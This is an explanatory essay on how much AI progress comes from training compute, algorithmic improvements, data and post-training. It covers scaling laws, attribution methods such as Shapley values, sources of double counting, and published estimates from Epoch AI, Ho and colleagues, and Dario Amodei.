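# How much of AI progress comes from pretraining compute, algorithms, data and post-training

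## The inputs to AI progress and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. These models have improved quickly, and researchers usually attribute the improvement to three inputs: computing power (compute), algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists the same three. Developers use all three inputs at several stages. Pretraining comes first, post-training refines the pretrained model, and inference is when people use the finished model. Some studies divide progress by input, others by stage, and many mix the two.

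### What developers can increase

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Researchers measure this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Developers raise pretraining compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying better ones.

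Better algorithms can train a better model on the same chips. A developer might change the architecture (how the network's layers process information), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters in response to errors), or the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers can also gather a larger or better corpus. They filter out poor pages, delete duplicates, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic text written by other models.

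Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that developers want. It used to take little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques of this kind and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. That no longer holds for every model. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, includes a guess that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 took about as much compute as all of GPT-4's pretraining.

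Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. Developers raise it by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers, or by generating many answers and choosing one. In one method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model produces 100 solutions to a math problem and a second model picks the best, which takes about 200 times as much compute as running the original model. Reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length, need extra compute in both post-training and inference, so their gains are hard to attribute to either one.

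The boundaries between the inputs are also unclear, so different analysts can credit the same improvement to algorithms, data or compute. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. Redwood Research says that whether new environments count as data or algorithms depends on how developers make them. A short program that generates thousands of tasks resembles an algorithm. Paying a large workforce to build tasks by hand is more like buying data, since a company can keep accumulating tasks with money and they do not multiply the value of its compute. If a model generates the tasks, the cost could reasonably count as training compute.

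### Loss and the scaling law

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Loss measures the error of these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 18% would have a loss of about 1.7, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Some studies use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.7 is a perplexity of about 5.5, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among five or six equally likely tokens.

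Loss matters here because it falls so predictably. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found smooth power laws linking it to model size, data and compute, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula that much of the later work starts from:

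L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These constants are specific to one collection of text and one family of models.

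A second relation, C ≈ 6ND, gives the training compute C in FLOP. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward through the network to find the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10% of this estimate.

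Gopher and Chinchilla show how the formulas work together. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, they used nearly the same compute, about 5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Gopher, the model-size penalty is 0.052 and the data penalty is 0.251. For Chinchilla, they are 0.084 and 0.163. The predicted loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94, which is almost a fifth of the loss that training could still remove. Most of this drop comes from splitting the compute differently between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla also beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

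The usual rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now deliberately go far past this ratio, because a small model with a lot of training takes little compute to run. They use more training compute than the minimum needed to reach the same loss in order to save inference compute.

Reinforcement learning, tools and better-chosen data can improve a model's work on real tasks without changing its next-token loss, so researchers also use broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that the model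 completes with a 50% success rate.

### Software progress as a shift of the curve

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines it using a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve rises to the right because, with the methods of a given year, more compute gives more capability. Better methods move the whole curve left because each level of capability then needs less compute. Many studies call software progress "algorithmic progress", but better data also moves the curve.

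The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's score, divided by the compute the new method used. Suppose an old method scores 60 on a test after 10^24 FLOP of training and would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 70. If a developer improves the software and scores 70 with 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then triples the physical compute, effective compute rises to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the original. On the logarithmic axis the two steps add, with software contributing 0.70 orders of magnitude and physical compute 0.48.

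Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that switching from the older rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text to the Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models.

A technique's compute-equivalent gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning that taught OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and more than 130 on some other language tasks. They found no gain on many others.

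The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on scale. Describing the improvement as a shifted curve assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, and researchers call the improvement scale-dependent. This is a problem for the most common way of estimating software progress, which subtracts the growth that compute would explain from the total growth in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate productivity, as the output growth that labor and capital leave unexplained. Such a residual includes the effect of anything the analyst left out. In the extreme case that the paper considers, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so progress eventually stops if compute is held fixed. The method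 would still attribute the whole gain to software.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, measures both the fall in compute at a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, affects the two measures very differently. It can cut the compute needed to copy an existing capability by a large factor, particularly when the analyst leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model, but it does not by itself allow the same compute budget to produce a capability that no model has reached.

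### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5× a year since 2020. This is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and adds up to about 10,000× over the period. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covered models up to May 2024, recommended a similar figure of 4–5× a year.

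Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5× a year, according to the dashboard, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year since 2023, which together give roughly 5× a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by 2.5× a year since 2024. If training compute and chip sales kept growing at these rates and training runs got no longer, the largest run's share of new chips would roughly double each year, which cannot go on for very long. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that growth in training compute would slow to about 3.5× a year, partly because companies would stop lengthening their runs.

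Compute for using models is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on November 18, 2026, that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6×.

### Why the division matters

The source of progress matters most plainly for forecasts. If capability comes mainly from compute, progress will slow when investors or chip factories can no longer keep up, but if it comes mainly from ideas, it might not. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a pessimistic case in which the time horizon grows with effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as research compute (the computation spent on experiments) allows. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress both directly and through algorithms, and halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.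 Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continues.

The authors tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but little in method. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, flattening somewhat at the top. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. Their most important assumption, that compute rather than researchers' work limits new algorithms, is untested. The 2033 date deserves less weight if AI systems are likely to do much of that work.

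Regulators also depend on the answer, because several rules use training compute as a stand-in for danger. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Software progress weakens such thresholds by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this compute falls between 3× and 60× a year. At 3× a year, the equivalent of a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the EU threshold in about two years. At 60×, it would do so in less than seven months.

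Thresholds based on training compute also miss gains from inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. In its example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or samples many answers. The numbers are hypothetical, but developers can trade training compute for inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning and distillation also let developers stay below a threshold. A compute limit would work better if most gains depended on scale, because small runs would then benefit little from the best methods.

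How quickly followers catch up depends on the same question. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an access effect, where cheaper training brings a given capability within reach of more developers, from a performance effect, where every developer gets more from its existing budget. The company with the most compute reaches a new capability first, and by the time further efficiency gains bring that capability within a smaller rival's budget, the leader has advanced further. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The leading companies could lengthen that delay by restricting access to their models' outputs if it is short mostly because of distillation, but not if it is short because of cheaper training.

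## Ways of dividing a gain among its causes, and how double counting arises

Developers rarely change one input at a time. A new model usually has more compute than the last one, a better architecture and cleaner data, and researchers observe only the total increase in its score. To credit part of that increase to compute, an analyst has to estimate scores for models that may never have existed, such as one with the old algorithm and the new compute budget, and then apply a rule for dividing the total. Researchers use four main rules, which can produce very different shares from the same numbers, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

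### One example under three rules

In a made-up example, a baseline model scores 20 on a test. More compute alone raises the score to 30, and a better algorithm alone raises it to 26. Both together raise it to 50, a total gain of 30 points.

Leave-one-out removes one input from the finished model and credits that input with the points lost. Without the extra compute the score would be 26 instead of 50, so compute gets 24 points. Without the better algorithm it would be 30, so the algorithm gets 20. The credits add up to 44, although the model gained only 30. Each credit is a correct estimate of how much worse the model would be without that input, which is what a regulator considering a cap on compute would want to know. But reading the credits as shares of the gain would attribute 80% to compute (24 of 30) and 67% to the algorithm (20 of 30), which adds up to more than 100%.

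We can add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the increase it produces. If compute comes first, it gets 10 points and the algorithm gets the remaining 20. If the algorithm comes first, it gets 6 and compute gets 24. The credits now sum to 30 either way, but the split depends on the order. This method suits a company that has already bought its chips and wants to know what a new optimizer adds. It suits a history of the whole field much less well, because compute and algorithms have grown together since 2012 and the analyst has to choose the order.

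The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages an input's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. v(S) is the score when the developer has improved only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is what input i adds to that group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, each weighted one half, so compute gets (10 + 24)/2 = 17 points and the algorithm gets (6 + 20)/2 = 13. This rule suits someone who needs shares that sum to the total and has no reason to prefer one order.

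| Rule | Compute | Algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Sequence, compute first | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sequence, algorithm first | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 17 | 13 | 30 |

The rules differ in how they assign 14 of the 30 points. Compute alone adds 10 points and the algorithm alone adds 6. The other 14, which statisticians call an interaction, appear only when the model has both, as would happen if the better algorithm helped mainly in large training runs. Leave-one-out counts these 14 points twice, once for compute and once for the algorithm. Adding in sequence gives all of them to whichever input is added last, and the Shapley value gives 7 to each.

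That even split is a convention. No experiment could show that compute contributed 7 of the 14 points, since neither compute nor the algorithm would have produced any of them without the other. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the inputs. Suppose "the algorithm" consists of an architecture and an optimizer, each worth 3 points alone and 6 together, and that the 14 extra points require the architecture, the optimizer and the compute. The scores in the example are unchanged, but the Shapley rule now divides the 14 points three ways. Compute's credit falls from 17 to 14.7 points, and the two algorithmic inputs together get 15.3, so the algorithm now gets more credit than compute only because the analyst counted it as two inputs.

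The rule also needs a score for every combination of inputs: four scores for two inputs, eight for three. Nobody has trained most of those combinations, so researchers usually estimate the missing scores with a fitted statistical model. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did this for image classifiers, dividing the progress among compute, data and algorithms. Its model was nonlinear, so the gain from one input depended on the level of the others, and the shares could not be calculated from the ratios of the coefficients. Ho and colleagues later used the same approach for language models, with four inputs: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the efficiency with which models used each.

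### Shares of log effective compute

The remaining rule divides up the growth in effective compute instead of a gain in test scores. Physical compute and software gains add up on a logarithmic scale, so each can be reported as a share of the total growth. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 the physical compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold, while progress in pretraining algorithms was worth another factor of about 22,000. These are 6.0 and 4.3 orders of magnitude, or 10.3 in total. Compute's share is therefore 58%, which they round up to "slightly under two-thirds".

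A forecaster who wants to extend the compute and algorithm trends separately needs a split between them, but that split does not show how much each improved the models' predictions. When Ho and colleagues applied Shapley values to the predicted fall in perplexity, they attributed 60–95% of it to compute scaling, depending on which pair of models they compared.

The logarithms add up because the method assumes no interaction between compute and algorithms. It uses the same efficiency gain, 22,000×, for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than 100× at small compute scales, and they argue that much of the rest appears only as training runs grow. If the true gain were 100× at the 2014 scale and 22,000× at the 2023 scale, the order of the changes would matter again. Scaling up first and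 then switching to the modern algorithms gives compute 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, the same 58%. Switching first gives algorithms only 2 and compute 8.3, or 81%. The Shapley share for compute would be 69%. The 58% is the lowest of these figures because it credits all of the interaction to algorithms. The 100× is an upper bound from a different and much smaller set of experiments, so these percentages illustrate the size of the problem and are not a better estimate.

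Some studies skip the efficiency estimate and compare rates of improvement. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) timed people doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks with help from a language model. It fitted the time taken against the model's date to get the total rate of improvement, and then against the model's training compute to get the rate from scaling. Compute accounted for about 56% of the reduction in time, and the study assigned the other 44% to algorithms. This is adding in sequence with compute first, so "algorithms" here means everything that compute did not explain, including better data and post-training. The fit can also overstate compute's share, because models with more training compute are usually newer, and some of the benefit of better algorithms can be counted as compute. The similarity between 56% and 58% is not evidence for either figure, since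 the first is a share of the time saved on office tasks and the second is a share of orders of magnitude of compute.

### Improvements that enter the sum twice

Leave-one-out counts an interaction twice because of how it is calculated. But most double counting in this field comes from careless accounting, where an analyst multiplies the growth in physical compute by an estimate of software progress even though both include some of the same improvement.

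Chips in a training run never reach their advertised speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A company runs at 60% utilization, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster has new communication problems. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%, which they can fairly call a 1.5× improvement. But if the cluster tripled in size, the company now has three times its original useful compute, and an analyst who multiplies 3× from chips by 1.5× from software will overstate the gain as 4.5×.

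The evidence suggests that a lot of engineering is of this kind. One commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilization figures for large training runs: 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Even including a 2019 figure of 30%, from a single chip, the highest is less than twice the lowest. Engineers kept utilization roughly level while clusters grew, which matters a great deal to the companies but adds almost nothing to the trend in efficiency. The method for estimating compute also matters, because the C ≈ 6ND rule counts the operations a training run needed. Any improvement in utilization has already helped make a bigger run possible, so under that rule it shows up as compute.

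**New chips.** Byrnes's other example involves quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the chip can process them faster. A company upgrades to a chip that supports more aggressive quantization, and its staff rework the training code until the method loses little accuracy. The price falls by a factor of 1.3. Staff at the company might call that algorithmic progress, while an outsider would see a chip with more peak FLOP per dollar and count the same gain as hardware progress. I do not think there is a clean way to assign it, since the gain required both the chip and the code. This is the same kind of interaction as the 14-point one, and as another commenter pointed out, some re-optimization is necessary every time the hardware changes. An analyst can avoid double counting by putting the gain in only one column.

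**The teacher's compute in distillation.** The standard example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a student with half of BERT's layers and 40% fewer parameters, and trained it to reproduce the probabilities that BERT assigned to words. It scored 77.0 on a standard set of language tasks, against 79.5 for BERT, the source of the often-repeated "97% of the performance". Training the student took 8 chips about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours.

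Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, and Epoch AI has since turned the figure into a saving of thirty to forty times. This looks like a mix-up between BERT and RoBERTa. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives the training time for BERT's base version as 79 hours on 64 chips of the same type, or about 5,070 chip-hours. By that measure, DistilBERT used about 14% of BERT's compute, a saving of about 7×. The 3% fits RoBERTa, a later model with a larger training run of 1,024 chips for a day, which is also the only model whose training compute Sanh and colleagues quote for comparison.

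Even the 7× saving leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, BERT. DistilBERT depended on its teacher more directly than most distilled models do, because Sanh and colleagues started it from every second layer of the trained BERT. When they started it from random parameters instead, its score dropped by 3.7 points, more than the whole gap between DistilBERT and BERT. Training both models took about 5,790 chip-hours, 14% more than training BERT alone. If ten students shared one teacher, each would account for about 1,230 chip-hours, including its share of the teacher's training, and the saving would be about 4×. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found more generally that distillation beats ordinary training, up to some compute level that depends on the student's size, when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. With one student and no existing teacher, ordinary training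 is generally better.

The double count appears when an analyst looks at the whole field. The teacher is usually a frontier model, so its training run is already in the trend for physical compute. The student then scores surprisingly high for its size, and the analyst records its compute saving as software progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model into smaller Qwen2.5 models. The apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI regards the difference between the two tests as suspicious, and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold.

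One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation can only be a one-time gain, because once every developer uses it, small models improve at the same pace as large ones. Byrnes answered that if the teachers improve every year, a student of a given size does too, so ever smaller students can reach any fixed score. Someone tracking the smallest model at that score would see steady efficiency gains, although much of the cause would be the compute used for the teachers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) and the European Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose AI both recommend counting the compute used for teacher models, for this sort of reason.

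Double counting can arise when post-training uses compute of its own. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 10^25 FLOP, spends another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and gets a result that the old method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match. The gain from reinforcement learning is 10× relative to pretraining compute, but only 5× relative to all training compute, because the company also doubled its compute. An analyst who multiplies the 10× by a compute trend that includes the reinforcement learning will report that effective compute grew 20×, when it grew 10×.

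This mattered little while post-training was cheap. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and billions. The extra compute is negligible at $1 million but not at hundreds of millions. Outsiders often cannot correct for it because, as Epoch AI notes, companies publish too little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

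**Separately measured gains that overlap.** Researchers often measure a technique by taking it out of a modern model and checking how much more compute the model then needs. This is leave-one-out, so multiplying the results for several techniques can overstate the total gain, for the same reason that 24 and 20 add up to more than 30 in the example. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9× for a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7×. Adding each technique by itself to an old model can cause the opposite error, because techniques that work well only together look too weak, just as compute alone and the algorithm alone account for only 16 of the 30 points in the example.

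### Amodei's compute multiplier

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei gives a widely quoted estimate of software progress, guessing that it now runs at about 4× a year. He calls an improvement a "2x compute multiplier" if it lets a company reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says frontier companies find many small multipliers of about 1.2×, some of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×. A 2020 paper by his team put the yearly gain at about 1.68×, but he notes that this left out hardware and running efficiency and that the pace has probably risen since.

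Amodei gives no derivation for his guess of 4×, and his only illustration concerns the price of using a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. The guess deserves some weight because Amodei was in a position to know what Anthropic's improvements were worth, but nobody outside the company can check it.

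Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, does not believe the figure of 4× a year as people usually repeat it. Seven years at that rate would come to about 16,000×, and Byrnes thinks any fair reading of the essay implies at least 3,000×. Yet apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes can find less than 10× from changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineering optimizations cannot fill the gap because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number takes at least one bit to store. Byrnes concludes that Amodei is probably counting restored utilization and new chips as algorithmic progress, while outsiders count them again as growth in compute.

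One objection from commenters on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* was that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not the rate for the last seven years. Byrnes reworded the post slightly but doubted that progress was much faster than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. Another commenter thought it could well be faster, given how quickly followers now catch up with existing capabilities. Amodei's essay supports the objection a little, because it applies the 4× trend to 2023 and 2024, which is a much more modest claim than a seven-year one. I would also discount the 3,000× figure. Byrnes supports it partly by multiplying three supposed 10× gains to get 1,000×, which assumes that the gains do not overlap.

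Another reader had always taken compute multipliers to include better data, and quoted the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who lists improved training datasets among their sources. That reading makes 4× much easier to believe. Byrnes replied that the essay's wording points to architecture and efficiency, which seems right to me, though the wording is loose enough to make this hard to settle. Another objection was that Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Byrnes relies on to argue that algorithmic gains are small, tested only about six of more than forty techniques. The Muon optimizer alone may be worth about 2×. One of the paper's researchers answered that it was meant to explain progress up to mid-2023 and deliberately left out later techniques. By then, Byrnes had raised the allowance for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10×.

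Double counting seems to me a fairer criticism of the people who use the number than of Amodei. His essay defines the multiplier in dollars and lists new hardware among its causes, and he uses it to estimate how much cheaper a model should be after a year. Mixing chips and algorithms is fine for that purpose. The essay doesn't make clear whether restored utilization inflates the 4× figure. If the 4× is the change in the cost of reaching a fixed score from one year to the next, a fall in utilization and its later recovery cancel out. If it is the product of all the multipliers that engineers reported during the year, the recovery counts and the fall does not.

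Multiplying the 4× by the growth in training compute counts better chips twice. Frontier training compute grows about 5× a year, so this would give a 20× yearly increase in effective compute. But a factor of about 1.5 in that growth comes from better chips, which the 4× already includes. The correct calculation multiplies the 4× by the growth in spending, about 3.5× a year, which gives 14×. Over three years, the first calculation gives about 8,000× and the second about 2,700×.

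## Statistical estimates from hundreds of past models

Outsiders can also estimate how fast software is improving from published results. Many papers report a model's score, release date, parameter count and amount of training text. When a newer model matches an older one with less compute, the software has probably improved, and with enough models an analyst can estimate the average rate of progress. Researchers have done this for image classifiers, for language models up to 2023 and for the chatbots released since. Their central estimates range from about 2.5× to nearly 60× a year.

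### Image classifiers

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They assumed that a model's accuracy depends on its effective compute and its effective data. Their formula for effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, was

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

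The ratio of α_year to α_compute measures how much extra compute one year is worth, in units of natural logarithm. The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so a year was worth about one unit, or 2.7 times as much compute. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty. On average, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months.

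Their Shapley shares depended heavily on which models they compared. Algorithms explained 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, to ResNeXt-101, and compute the other 29%. From ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, algorithms explained only 25%, compute 50% and additional training images 25%.

### Extending the scaling law to language models

Ho and colleagues applied the method to text. They gathered perplexity scores for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and from 25 tests of their own. The scores were for two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older English collection, the Penn Treebank. Only 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the score, date, parameter count and dataset size that the analysis needed. Their training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude.

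Ho and colleagues started from the Hoffmann formula and replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If b were 0.7, a billion tokens would improve a model as much as two billion did a year earlier. Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

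The fitted coefficients, a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.90, together multiply effective compute by about 2.6 a year. Across resamples of the data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3× to 1.8× a year). The paper's widely quoted "3× a year" is the 2.7× median, rounded.

The fit gives much weaker evidence of where the improvement came from. Neither yearly effect was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When a resample raised the estimate of one, it lowered the estimate of the other, and their sum was positive in 95% of resamples. The data therefore support the conclusion that software improved, but they barely separate better use of parameters from better use of data. Anson Ho, one of the paper's joint lead authors, has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to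 parameters.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications, combining 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. Some versions let the constants differ among the three test texts, some allowed progress in only N or only D, and some let the exponents α and β change. The team tested each specification by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing score. The one they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. Its average squared error was 0.049, compared with at least 0.063 for versions with no software progress, which is good evidence that the time trend is real.

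The size of the trend is less certain. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. When the team counted repeated passes through the training text and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9. When they removed all transformers, the architecture behind nearly every current language model, the median barely changed, but the remaining data were no longer enough to rule out zero progress.

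The fitted exponents are also suspiciously small, at 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 in the Hoffmann experiments. Ho and colleagues think this is because about 80% of the models with known compute used less than 10^22 FLOP, a range where the competing scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Another possible cause is that laboratories with better methods choose different amounts of data. According to *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), this could have inflated the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of nine or biased it the other way.

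Changes in the training text also affect perplexity. In one reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the training set the same size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals almost four years of software progress in the fit, which lowers perplexity by about 10% a year. Ho and colleagues expect this effect to distort only a few scores in their dataset, but they acknowledge that their formula cannot separate better data from better use of data.

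### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

The paper's best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain from software between 2014 and 2023, is extrapolated from the 7.8-month doubling time of the ten best versions. The 8.4-month doubling time would give a gain of about 11,000-fold over the same period.

A small error in a doubling time becomes a large one over nine years. The total gain is about 230× with a doubling time of 14.3 months and more than 30 million× with one of 4.5 months. If physical compute grew a million-fold, as the paper estimates, it could account for 72% of the growth in effective compute in the first case and 44% in the second. The paper's "slightly under two-thirds" is near the middle of that range and is only a rough estimate.

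No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because observing such a gain directly would require an early researcher to have used an enormous amount of compute on an old method. They also warn against concluding that modern methods could shrink a large old model's training run by that factor, since some improvements may work only at large scale.

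The same formula can be used to estimate the gain from a single invention. Adding a term for transformers yielded an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate and about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

### The Shapley table

Ho and colleagues calculated their Shapley shares for pairs of landmark models. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. An LSTM is an RNN with a better memory. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers from OpenAI.

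| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Scaling total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-2 | 42.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 21.8% | 75% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 89% |

The last column adds the first two, giving the share of progress that a developer could have achieved by training a larger model on more text with unchanged methods. In the full table, this share ranges from 60% to 95%, and is highest for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. The paper labels it "compute scaling", but Epoch AI's summary describes it more clearly as compute and training data together. Algorithms account for the remaining 5–40%.

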